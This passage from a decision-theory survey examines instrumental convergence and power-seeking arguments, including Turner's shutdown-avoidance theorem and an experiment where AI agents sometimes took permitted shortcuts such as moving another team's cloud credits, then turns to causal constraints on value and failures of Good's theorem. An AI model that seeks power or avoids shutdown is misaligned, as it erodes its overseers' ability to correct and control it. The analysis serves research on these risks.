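| A relabelled copy strictly inside its own set | Chooses it more often than not |

An option can give more power under the third definition without random agents tending to choose it. Suppose the first option gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y in the first option produces one of the lotteries in the second, so the second gives more power. But every agent that prefers X to Y takes the first option and every agent that prefers Y to X takes the second, so random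 agents divide equally between them.

No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Tarsney proves this by comparing two kinds of power over three outcomes. The first lets an agent eliminate any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, prefers the first power because its expected utility is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that is harder to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, prefers the second because it expects 3/5 rather than 1/2.

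An agent would rather eliminate an outcome than boost one if it places the middle outcome more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. With the evenly spread utilities used above, this is true of two-thirds of agents. In a population where nearly every agent placed the middle outcome below that point, nearly all would rather boost an outcome.

Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more is often risky. He expects it to predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Power in his sense does not always come at other people's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza.

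### Doubts about random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis does not distinguish the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

He also models random goals differently. An agent's utility for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and the utilities of different outcomes are independent. He proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two.

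This depends on how we sample the agents' goals. Given a choice between getting X for certain and an even chance of Y or Z, half of Gallow's agents prefer each option. If each agent instead wants only one of the three outcomes and does not care about the other two, two-thirds prefer the gamble. If each agent wants only to avoid one of the three, two-thirds prefer the certainty. The goals are distributed symmetrically over X, Y and Z in all three populations, so we cannot work out what an agent will probably do from this symmetry alone.

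Gallow does find that his random agents are somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their current desires in many situations, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds the case for keeping one's desires the most plausible on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require even that.

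The bias towards later choices appears when an agent sees five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will pass up the first. Each of the five complete plans is still as likely to be preferred as any other, but four of them begin with waiting. Gallow's result about pairs of acts is therefore compatible with most such agents taking the same first step.

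But a bias towards keeping choices open can make an agent more likely to risk its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so the bias makes it more likely to play. He adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

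Gallow thinks outcomes should also include how the agent reached them, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave out. For example, an agent might simply dislike seizing power. Tarsney grants that no choice would then be certain, but replies that if we know nothing about an agent's tastes, the agent is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so the overall tendency could remain.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by counting possible goals. He criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered every way of reassigning an agent's rewards among the states it could reach, and showed that under most assignments the agent does best by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so under most assignments the agent does best by avoiding it.

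Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most assignments of value favour going there. Either designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Thorstad adds that training does not assign values at random. By comparison, he is not likely to harm an old lady just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

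Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random or nearly random goals. He responds to those who find the tendency to seek power too slight by arguing that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be worrying enough. This answers the objection that the probability is too small, but it does not show that the probability applies to trained systems.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

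Researchers can study trained systems by changing whether an action is useful and keeping the rest of the situation the same. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices* with AI agents working on seven computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud-computing credits from another team's budget. The rules permitted the shortcut in two versions of each task, but it helped to complete the task in only one of those two versions.

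Ten models attempted each version of each task three times, for 210 attempts per version. The agents took the shortcut in 17 attempts (8.1 per cent) when it was useful and in one (0.5 per cent) when it was useless.

The agents had permission in both versions, so permission alone cannot explain the difference. A general tendency to move credits or override controls cannot explain it either, because it should have led the agents to take useless shortcuts about as often as useful ones. The comparison is therefore evidence that the agents took some shortcuts because those shortcuts helped with the task.

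This comparison is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's thesis, which is about agents with many different final goals. The agents worked on tasks that someone had given them, and the comparison changed how useful the means was while keeping the end the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the thesis. To test it, researchers would have to give agents very different goals in the same surroundings and see whether they still used the same means. The official procedure was also available in both versions, which may be why the agents did not use the shortcut in 193 of the 210 attempts where it was useful.

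## Whether ends can be kept apart from means, and whether causal facts constrain value

The gardener values green grass as an end and uses the weather forecast as a means. The case for convergent means, that agents who value different things will want some of the same tools, relied on this distinction. The main theories of rational choice treat it differently, since Savage's includes it from the start but in Jeffrey's someone has to add it. A more recent, stronger proposal is that an agent's causal beliefs should restrict the utilities it assigns.

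### Value that belongs only to outcomes

*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) describes an act in Savage's theory as a function from states to outcomes, like each row of the gardener's decision table. Only outcomes have utilities of their own. Rain is a state, so it has a probability but no utility. Savage's theory determines what the gardener should do at any given probability of rain, but not how good rain would be.

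David Lewis started from possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything could be. Rabinowicz (2009) explains in *Letters from Long Ago* that Lewis's value function measures how satisfactory an agent would find it for a given world to be the actual one. Many worlds differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, so we can group them. A *value-level proposition* settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Gallow defines it in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* as a proposition that is true only in worlds of equal value. "Green grass, no bother" is a value-level proposition for the gardener, because every such world is worth 10 to him, whether rain or a neighbour's sprinkler kept the grass green. Rain is not one, because a rainy world is worth 10 if he left the lawn alone and 6 if he watered it.

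The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls these propositions the agent's "concerns", and holds that any set of beliefs is compatible with any assignment of utilities to the concerns. If the gardener discovered that rain does not help grass, he would have to change his plans, but green grass without the bother would still be worth 10 to him.

### Desirability for everything

Jeffrey's theory does have an answer, because it gives every proposition a desirability by averaging over the ways it could be true. If the gardener has a 50% chance of watering, whatever the weather, rain has a desirability of 8 and a dry day has 3.

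Green grass can come about in three equally likely ways: rain with watering (6), rain without watering (10), and watering on a dry day (6). Its desirability is the average, about 7.33. So rain is more desirable than green grass, even though he values green grass and is indifferent to rain in itself. Rain is better news because the chance that he went to the trouble of watering is 50 per cent given rain, but two-thirds given green grass.

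The figures 8 and 7.33 do not reveal which of the two is an end and which is a means. They also depend on his beliefs so closely that we can work backwards from them, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. "Either it rains or it doesn't" has a desirability of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. His probability of rain must then be

(5.5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.5

If he were certain to water, all three desirabilities would be 6. The formula would give zero divided by zero, so his desires would no longer reveal what he believed about the weather.

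Jeffrey's theory still lets us distinguish ends from means. We can look for propositions whose desirability stays the same whatever detail we add. Adding "and it rained" to "green grass, no bother" leaves the desirability at 10, whereas adding "no bother" to "green grass" raises it from 7.33 to 10. This test picks out Lewis's value-level propositions.

To find out which features of an outcome he values, we vary one and hold the others fixed. Turning brown grass green adds 10 to the outcome's value whether or not he had to water it. The textbook's example is a flat of 200 square metres. You might be sorry to learn that you were going to rent one, because it would probably be expensive and far from the centre, but at a given price and location you would want the extra space. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three features, separate values for each can be added up if the agent's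 ranking of outcomes that differ in some features never depends on the features they share.

Something can have a derived desirability without being a means. The desirability of "green grass with bother, or brown grass without" depends on the desirability of its two parts and on how likely the gardener thinks each is, but it is not a means to either. An agent might also value a gamble partly for itself. *The intrinsic value of risky prospects* shows that, on one way of representing attitudes to risk in Jeffrey's framework, a prospect's value is the sum of its intrinsic value and its instrumental value, where the instrumental value comes only from what the prospect might lead to.

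Savage and Jeffrey can therefore both describe the gardener. They disagree about whether a theory of choice must treat the distinction between ends and means as basic, but neither uses causal facts to criticize what the gardener values.

### Using causal beliefs to constrain utility

In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (July 2026), Olav Vassend proposed that causal beliefs should often guide judgements about which values depend on which. His first example is a headache pill. Taking it is worth more to you if you have a headache, because you believe that it relieves headaches. If you discovered that it had no effect, having a headache should no longer change how much taking the pill is worth to you.

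To state the rule, he needs a measure of how much one thing adds to the value of another. The *conditional value* of x given y is

u(x given y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Green grass is worth 10 to the gardener, and green grass with the bother of watering is worth 6. The conditional value of the bother given green grass is therefore 6 − 10 = −4.

Conditional probability uses division, but subtraction suits utility better because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we add 100 to utilities of 6 and 10, their difference is still −4, but their ratio changes from 0.6 to about 0.96. Vassend proves that, under some mild conditions, subtraction is the only definition that does not depend on where we put the zero.

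His rule is a counterpart of the *Causal Markov Condition*, a standard principle about probability. According to that principle, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further evidence about it.

The *value Causal Markov Condition* reverses the direction. Once we fix a variable's direct effects, the value it adds should not depend on anything else except its causes. In Vassend's terms, a variable's direct effects *screen off* its non-ancestors, meaning everything that does not directly or indirectly cause it. The condition holds in the grass example because, if we fix the grass as green, rain adds no value whether or not the gardener watered.

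We predict an effect from its causes, so probabilities run from causes to effects. Value runs the other way because a cause is worth having partly for what it produces. To find which values the rule requires to be independent, we can reverse every arrow in the diagram and use the ordinary d-separation test.

### The antibiotic and the risk factor

In Vassend's main example, a doctor is deciding whether to give a patient an antibiotic. The antibiotic may relieve the symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. Both effects influence how long the patient stays in hospital and the patient's welfare afterwards. Some patients have a risk factor that makes the reaction more likely.

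The antibiotic's direct effects are relief and the reaction, so the rule requires that

u(antibiotic given relief, reaction and risk factor) = u(antibiotic given relief and reaction)

This seems right. If we suppose either that the patient will have the reaction or that they won't, the risk factor makes no further difference to what the antibiotic is worth.

The doctor should still ask about the risk factor. She does not know whether there will be a reaction, and the antibiotic is a worse prospect for a patient who is prone to one. The rule limits conditional values, in which we suppose that the direct effects have already turned out a certain way. The risk factor can still change the probability of those effects, and therefore the antibiotic's expected utility.

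Now suppose researchers discover that the risk factor does not cause the reaction. The risk factor then has no influence on anything the antibiotic affects. The rule therefore requires the antibiotic to have the same value whether or not the risk factor is present, even when we assume nothing about the reaction.

The rule gives sensible results only if the diagram includes every effect that two of its variables share, a requirement that Vassend calls *value sufficiency*. If someone left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would seem unrelated to the antibiotic, and the rule would wrongly require the doctor to ignore the risk factor. Similarly, if you valued orange juice the same whichever medicine you were taking, and then learned that the juice and your medicine together cause a nasty side effect, you would have to add the side effect to the diagram and revise the values of both.

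A follower of Savage can agree with all these verdicts without accepting the rule. When the doctor learns that the risk factor is harmless, she changes the probability of a reaction and recalculates, but her utilities for relief, reactions and welfare stay the same. The same is true of the headache pill example. These examples show that an act's value should depend on causal beliefs, which nobody in the dispute denies, but not that causal beliefs should constrain the utilities of outcomes.

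### Adding up the parts

If an agent's utilities obey the rule, we can calculate the utility of a whole situation by adding one term for each variable:

u(everything) = Σ u(variable given its direct effects)

The sum works for any set of variables that includes every direct effect of its members. In Vassend's example, high welfare is worth 100 and low welfare 0. A long hospital stay subtracts 10, relief adds 10 and a reaction subtracts 30. The antibiotic itself adds 5 if the patient gets relief and has no reaction. If a patient takes it, gets relief, has no reaction, leaves hospital soon and ends up with high welfare, the total is 100 + 10 + 5 = 115.

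This can save a lot of work. The full diagram has eight variables, and if each has two possible values, there are 256 combinations to assess. The separate terms require only 42 judgements.

The formula also generalizes an equation that Richard Bellman made famous in the 1950s. Suppose that each state of the world leads to just one later state, and that what each state adds does not depend on what comes next. The formula then becomes

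value from now on = reward now + value from the next state on

Researchers in reinforcement learning often use equations of this form. Vassend calls his version "Bellman-type" because it contains no probabilities and no policy for choosing actions, but he says one can add probabilities by taking averages. He also notes that the simple equation can fail if what a state adds depends on what follows it, in which case we need the longer formula, or if the diagram omits a shared effect.

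Vassend thinks the main benefit comes when causal beliefs change. Suppose the doctor also gives a drug that prevents adverse reactions. The antibiotic can no longer cause one, so relief is now its only direct effect. She has to reconsider what the antibiotic adds given relief, but she can keep her terms for relief, length of stay and welfare. In the illustration, the antibiotic now adds 2, and the total for a patient who gets relief, leaves soon and ends up well is 112.

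That number is where the third position departs from the first. The patient has taken the antibiotic, got relief, had no reaction, left soon and ended up well, just as before, but the total has fallen from 115 to 112. On Savage's view, this could be right only if the doctor cared about something else that had changed, such as the patient having to take a second drug. Vassend's rule allows a change in the causal structure to alter the value of the same facts, though it doesn't require the value to fall, and he chose the numbers only to show how the method works.

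*Causality* (2018) takes the opposite approach. It uses an agent's causal diagram to restrict what the agent believes would happen under different interventions, and assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same under all of them.

### Three premises

Vassend derives the rule from three assumptions.

1. *Child mediation.* Once we fix a variable's direct effects, its later effects make no difference to the value it adds. It can influence them only through the direct ones.
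2. *Utility modularity.* If an intervention leaves part of the diagram unchanged, it leaves the utilities for that part unchanged too.
3. *The CDT property*, which takes its name from causal decision theory. When someone intervenes on a variable, the value it adds, given all its effects, does not depend on anything it does not affect.

The antibiotic example shows how the three premises combine. Apart from its causes and direct effects, every variable in the diagram is either a later effect, such as the length of stay, or something the antibiotic does not influence, such as the risk factor. By the third premise, the risk factor is irrelevant once we fix all the antibiotic's effects, at least in a diagram where someone has intervened to give it. By the second, the same is true in the original diagram. By the first, the later effects make no difference once we fix relief and the reaction, so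 we need to fix only those two.

### Rain as news and rain as an intervention

Evidential decision theorists reject the third premise because they judge an act by how good the news of it would be, including what that news indicates about things the act does not affect. *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues for their side with a case in which an agent who judges acts only by their effects chooses a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

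If we measure value by Jeffrey's desirability, the gardener breaks the rule too, without any unusual bets. Green grass has a desirability of 7.33, and green grass with rain has 8, so rain adds 0.67 given green grass. But rain adds nothing once we also know whether he watered. The value that rain adds given its direct effect therefore depends on what we know about his watering, even though watering does not cause rain. His tastes are not at fault, since rain is good news when the grass is green only because it makes it less likely that he had to water.

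The result changes if we make these things happen instead of learning about them. Suppose the wizard who controls the weather turns the grass green by magic. The gardener is still as likely to water as not, so his expected utility is 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. His expected utility is still 8 if the wizard also makes it rain. Rain now adds nothing to it, whether or not we know that he watered, as the rule requires.

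Vassend presents his theory as neutral between accounts of utility, and says his definition of conditional value makes sense in several frameworks, including Jeffrey's. He is right about the definition, but the gardener's case shows that the rule is not a reasonable requirement on desirabilities that measure news value. The rule suits utilities that measure what would follow if we set the variables ourselves, or what each variable contributes in its own right.

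Vassend also denies that his rule depends on causal decision theory. His premises are enough to establish the rule, but he does not claim that they are necessary, so rejecting one of them does not show that the rule is false. An evidential theorist could accept the rule for the values of complete outcomes, where the gardener's utility is 10 for green grass minus 4 for the bother, but would need a different argument for it.

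### Tastes that nothing downstream explains

Many philosophers hold that reason cannot criticize what an agent ultimately wants. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* cites David Hume, who thought it would not be unreasonable to let the world end to avoid a scratched finger. On this view, the headache pill is an easy case, because learning that it doesn't work undermines the derived desire for the pill but not the basic desire to be free of pain.

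Hubin distinguishes a desire that is irrational in itself from one that is irrational only because of the agent's other desires or beliefs. Vassend's rule could at most reveal irrationality of the second kind, by showing that an agent's values do not fit its causal beliefs. A follower of Hume therefore has to defend the stronger claim that basic desires never have to fit beliefs at all.

In an older dispute about whether beliefs constrain desires, Lewis argued in 1988 that a rational agent's desire for something cannot always match its belief about how good that thing is, because this would conflict with the standard theory of belief and choice. *Desire Expectation Invariance* replies that his proof relied on a false assumption. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that one argument against tying desires to beliefs fails, and those beliefs are about value, not causes.

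A better test is a person whose basic desires break Vassend's rule. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who cares only about how much pleasure she and her three friends have, and who prefers all four to have the same amount. If three of them have a pleasure level of 2, she would rather the fourth were at 2 than at 8, but if three are at 8, she has the opposite preference.

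Suppose that the four people live far apart, and that nothing depends on the pleasure of more than one of them. Their levels of pleasure then share no effects, so the rule requires each person's pleasure to add the same value however much pleasure the others have, and the egalitarian breaks this rule. We cannot reconcile her view with the rule by adding "equality" to the diagram as a shared effect, because equality consists in the four levels being the same and is not caused by them.

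She can still be a causal decision theorist. If the other three are at 8 and she can raise the fourth from 2 to 8, she will do it, because everyone would then be equal. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory all asked what would happen if the agent performed an act, and "they would all be equal" is a correct answer to that question. Lewis's theory lets her rank possible worlds however she likes. The CDT property is therefore stronger than causal decision theory, because it assumes that the value of what an act changes does not depend on what the act leaves unchanged.

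That assumption is often convenient. *Separability* points out that we can judge options by their futures alone if doing so ranks them in the same order as judging them by the whole world. It does for the gardener, but it may not for someone who wants her friends to be equal.

Vassend says that some values fall outside the rule because they depend on things that cannot be causes or effects, such as whether utilitarianism is true. This exception does not cover the egalitarian, because a person's pleasure can be a cause or an effect. He could reply that he claims only that rational agents should *often* follow the rule, and that she is an exception. But then we need some way to tell when an agent may break it.

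### Valuing a means, or where something came from

The rule allows an agent to value a means for its own sake. If the gardener enjoyed watering, the term for watering given the state of the grass would be positive instead of −4, and the sum would be calculated the same way. Vassend adds that the rule is compatible with the view that an act's value depends on its motive and not its consequences. The motive is one of the act's causes, and the rule does not require us to ignore causes.

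He makes the same point about history in general. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one, and refuses to swap it for the blue one even for £1. She cares about keeping what she already owns as well as which mug she has. A diagram with an arrow from buying the mug to having it can represent this, because the term for buying the mug may depend on whether she still has it.

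But the permission does not extend far back. Suppose the gardener treasures the rose by his door because his grandmother planted it. Her planting it led to a rose being there last year, which led to one being there today. By the first premise, once we know that there was a rose last year, the value of her having planted it cannot depend on whether the rose is still alive. Yet if the rose had died in the winter, it might no longer matter to him who had planted it.

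If what he values is the pleasure of looking at her rose, we can solve the problem by adding to the diagram his memory of her planting it. The memory is another direct effect of the planting, and together with the living rose it causes his pleasure. This will not work if he wants the rose to be hers whether or not he remembers the planting. We could also leave last year's rose out of the diagram, so that an arrow runs straight from the planting to today's rose and the rule permits his attachment. But whether it is reasonable for him to love the rose should not depend on how many stages of its life we draw.

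### What would settle the matter

The standard way to show that preferences are irrational is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it with less money and nothing in return. Vassend mentions that Richard Bradley has used such an argument to defend the subtractive definition of conditional value. It is hard to see how a money pump argument could support the rule itself. The egalitarian ranks every outcome consistently and can maximize expected utility, so no money pump would exploit her.

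A defender of the rule must therefore argue that it is unreasonable to value certain combinations of things, such as equality between people who never interact, or a living rose together with its distant origin. If these values are reasonable, the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, although it could still be a useful assumption for agents who, like the doctor and the gardener, care only about what their choices bring about.

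Researchers could test how useful the rule is by asking people for their utilities, changing what they believe about one causal link, and seeing whether the only values that change are the ones the rule identifies. Vassend also suggests using the rule in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the rule would exclude some of them. If the rewards it excluded were usually wrong, that would be a good reason to use the rule, but it would not show that the egalitarian had made a mistake.

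## Whether looking can change or reveal what is at stake

Looking at something before making a choice is an act, so it can have effects, and it can also be evidence about things it does not affect. Good's theorem assumes that the act of looking neither affects nor is evidence about anything that matters to the choice. The gardener's forecast fits this assumption because reading it does not bring rain and is not a sign of rain. When the assumption fails, an agent can have reason to refuse free information.

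### Experiments that change what they measure

In *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, Pruss (2026) imagines someone who will be offered a bet that a car has more than 10 gallons of fuel. She could start the engine and read the gauge, but the engine would burn some fuel and make the bet less likely to win. That harm could outweigh the benefit of knowing how much fuel there is.

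Good's theorem also does not directly cover harmless experiments that nobody would otherwise run. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and you can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the next toss is heads. If someone offers to tell you how the previous toss landed, the theorem applies, because that toss has a result whether or not you hear it. If someone instead offers to toss the coin an extra time before you bet, there will be a result only if you accept. Pruss holds that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

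The extra toss is still worth having. Without it, the chance of heads is 0.75 and the bet is worth 15 cents. If you toss first, you have a 0.75 chance of seeing a head, which raises the bet's value to about 23 cents. If you see a tail, you learn that the coin is fair and decline the bet. The average value with the toss is 17.5 cents, so the toss is worth 2.5 cents.

To show why this holds more generally, Pruss adds a third option, which is to run the experiment without learning the result. He then makes three assumptions:

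- Running the experiment without learning the result leaves the expected utility of every bet unchanged.
- Given any particular result, learning it leaves the expected utility of every bet unchanged.
- Each result is as likely if the agent learns it as if the agent does not.

The first assumption, which the fuel gauge violates, implies that not running the experiment is exactly as good as running it and staying ignorant. Good's theorem and the other two assumptions together imply that running it and learning the result is at least as good as running it and staying ignorant. So running it and learning the result is at least as good as not running it.

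The argument fails if the third option is impossible. If observing a quantum system produces the result, nobody can run the experiment without observing it. Pruss does not know whether this problem is deep or merely technical, but he would bet at even odds that it is technical. He also sets aside cases like Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about something it cannot affect.

### Newcomb's problem

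In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. We can describe the same problem with two different pairs of states:

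| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in his course notes *Evidential and Causal Decision*, evidential and causal theorists can use the same formula for expected utility and disagree only about which states to put in it. Evidential theorists require states whose probabilities are the same given each act, so in Newcomb's problem they can use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Causal theorists require states that the acts do not affect, so they use "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000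 more than taking one, whatever the probability that the opaque box is full.

On the evidential theory, taking one box is better even if the predictor is much less accurate than this, as long as it is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

### Looking in the box

Now suppose you can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Whatever you see, both theories tell you to take both boxes, because you get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if the box is empty.

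An agent who follows the evidential theory therefore knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. She expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that she would pay $1 to avoid seeing the contents. With these figures, she would pay up to $979,000. A causal theorist would take both boxes either way, so she has no reason to pay to look or to avoid looking.

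Good's proof gives the wrong answer for the evidential agent because it uses the probabilities she has before deciding whether to look. If she is sure that she will decline the offer and take one box, she is 99 per cent confident that the box is full. The proof then gives looking an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But on her theory, looking is strong evidence that the box is empty.

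David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think refusing to look in the box is a less damaging example of this than it appears. The agent pays to stop herself from taking both boxes later, which she now considers the worse choice. If she could commit herself to taking one box, she would not need to pay.

### A window and a note

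Causal decision theorists sometimes refuse free information too, as Schwarz shows in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one of his cases, you choose between a black box and a white box, and you can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, but a reliable predictor has filled them based on whether it expected you to look. You are 50% confident that it expected you to look.

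| | It predicted that you would look | It predicted that you would not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the black box | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Take the white box | $0 | $2 | $1 |

If you don't look, you will take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If you look, you will become confident that the predictor expected this, and you will take the black box. But looking does not change what is in the boxes, so on the causal theory the black box still has only a 50 per cent chance of containing $1. Looking therefore has an expected payoff of $0.50, and you should not look.

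The harm comes from learning that you looked, which changes which box you take, and not from the weather report itself. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher 1990) showed that, under causal decision theory, it can be rational to refuse a free observation in cases like this, but never if the agent can control its future choices. If you could look and still take the white box, you would expect $1 whether or not you looked.

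Some causal theorists also require an act to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still seems best to an agent who is about to perform it. Skyrms mentions William Harper's proposal to add this requirement to causal theory. If you are about to look, you should think that the money is in the black box, which you will take, and that you would have taken the empty white box if you had not looked. So looking is ratifiable. By similar reasoning, not looking is ratifiable too, so looking is permitted but not required.

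In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has worked out which of the two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either. She has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Without her knowledge, a bystander has seen the contents and offers you a note naming the box with the money. You are 90 per cent confident that the note is right.

If you leave the note unread, you will take the box the psychologist expected you to take and get $1. If you read it, you will follow it and have an expected payoff of $0.90. You should therefore leave it unread.

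Good's proof fails here because your choice of box is evidence about where the money is. Reading the note is not, apart from what the note says. Before choosing, you think each box equally likely to contain the dollar, so causal theory values each at $0.50, although you are sure that you will end up with $1. The proof assumes that choosing without information is worth the same as the best available act, $0.50. It therefore treats the note as a gain of $0.40, when reading it would lose you $0.10.

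Evidential theorists refuse the information in all three cases. The table assumes that the predictor at the window and the psychologist are never wrong.

| | Causal theory: without looking | Causal theory: looking | Evidential theory: without looking | Evidential theory: looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's opaque box | Equal to looking | Equal to not looking | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The window | $1 | $0.50 | $2 | $1 |
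| The bystander's note | $1 | $0.90 | $1 | $0.90 |

### Attempts to repair the theorem

Skyrms accepted that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory, but argued that it holds for causal decision theory. In his version of the causal theory, a state includes all the facts that, together with the act, fix the chance of each consequence. The expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(state) × P(consequence | A and state) × U(consequence, A and state)

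where the sum runs over every combination of a state and a consequence. He gave two conditions and argued that the theorem holds whenever both are met:

1. The result of an observation does not change the utility of any consequence, given the act and the state.
2. The result does not change the chance of any consequence, given the act and the state.

The first is a precise version of the idea that the information is free. Skyrms thought the second holds whenever the theory is properly applied, because the act and the state already determine the chances.

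Both conditions hold in the window case and the note case. At the window, for example, if the black box contains $1, taking it yields $1 whether or not it is raining. Yet under causal theory, the agent should not look in either case, so the two conditions are not enough. Even when they hold, the act of looking or the choice of a box can still be evidence about the state.

Schwarz reconstructs the proof using what an agent should believe on the supposition that it performs each act. In the evidential version, to suppose an act is to condition on it. In the causal version, it is to consider what would happen if the agent performed the act. His two conditions are roughly these:

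1. Each result is as likely if you choose without looking, whichever act you choose, as it is if you look.
2. When a result is true, you are as likely to get a given amount of utility from an act if you have learned the result as if you have not.

Newcomb's problem violates the evidential version of the first condition, because the opaque box is probably full if you take only that box without looking, and probably empty if you look. A crime novel violates the second condition if learning who the villain is would spoil it.

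According to Schwarz, the window case violates the first condition. That is true if we count "it is raining and I have looked" as the result, which cannot be true unless you look. If the result is only "it is raining", the condition holds, because looking does not affect the weather. The case instead violates another assumption of the proof, that you learn the result and nothing else. The note satisfies both conditions on the causal version but, as Schwarz acknowledges, violates the separate assumption that not looking is worth as much as the best act.

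Refusing free information therefore does not by itself discredit a decision theory. The proof is valid, so an agent who maximizes expected utility will never pay to avoid information when all of the proof's assumptions hold. If she refuses, at least one assumption is false in her situation. She may still be using a bad theory to estimate the value of looking, but critics have to argue for that separately.

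### Information and control

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem can fail even without a predictor. One of their examples is a clock with a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. The face has no markings, so at a glance you can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

You can buy a bet that the hand's position is odd, a bet that it is even, or neither. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, you think each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so you should buy neither. Suppose you look and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions you cannot rule out are even, so you think the even bet has a two-thirds chance of winning. You buy it and lose 60 cents. If the hand is at an even position, you buy the odd bet and also lose. You know all this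 in advance, so you should not look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that you cannot locate the hand by taking the middle of the range you have learned, because you cannot tell exactly what that range is. When the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You therefore cannot rule out that it is at 52, in which case you would have learned that it was at 51, 52 or 53. Good's proof does not cover this case, because it applies only if the possible results never overlap.

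One can object that people always know what evidence they have, or that a glance would make the middle position seem likelier than its neighbours. If you became 80 per cent confident of the true position, you would buy the winning bet and be glad you had looked. Ahmed and Salow answer that, with suitably priced bets, their example works whenever each neighbouring position gets a probability above 25 per cent. They argue only that eyesight might work this way, in which case "look before you leap" is not a platitude.

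In its place they propose *Conditionality*, the principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. Suppose the gardener could set a machine to water the lawn only if a sensor detected no rain, and each watering bothered him as much as doing it himself. He could expect 8, as much as with perfect information about the weather, without ever learning whether it rained. He couldn't lose by having the machine, because he could also set it to water always or never.

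Looking helps when it lets the agent make her choice depend on the facts in any way she likes. Looking at the clock does not give her this control. If she had it, she could decide to buy neither bet wherever the hand was, but after looking she will buy one anyway. Ahmed and Salow do not discuss Newcomb's problem, but the same reasoning fits an evidential theorist deciding whether to look in the opaque box. She would like to look and then take only that box whatever she sees, but she knows that after looking she would take both.

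### Rivals who respond to what one knows

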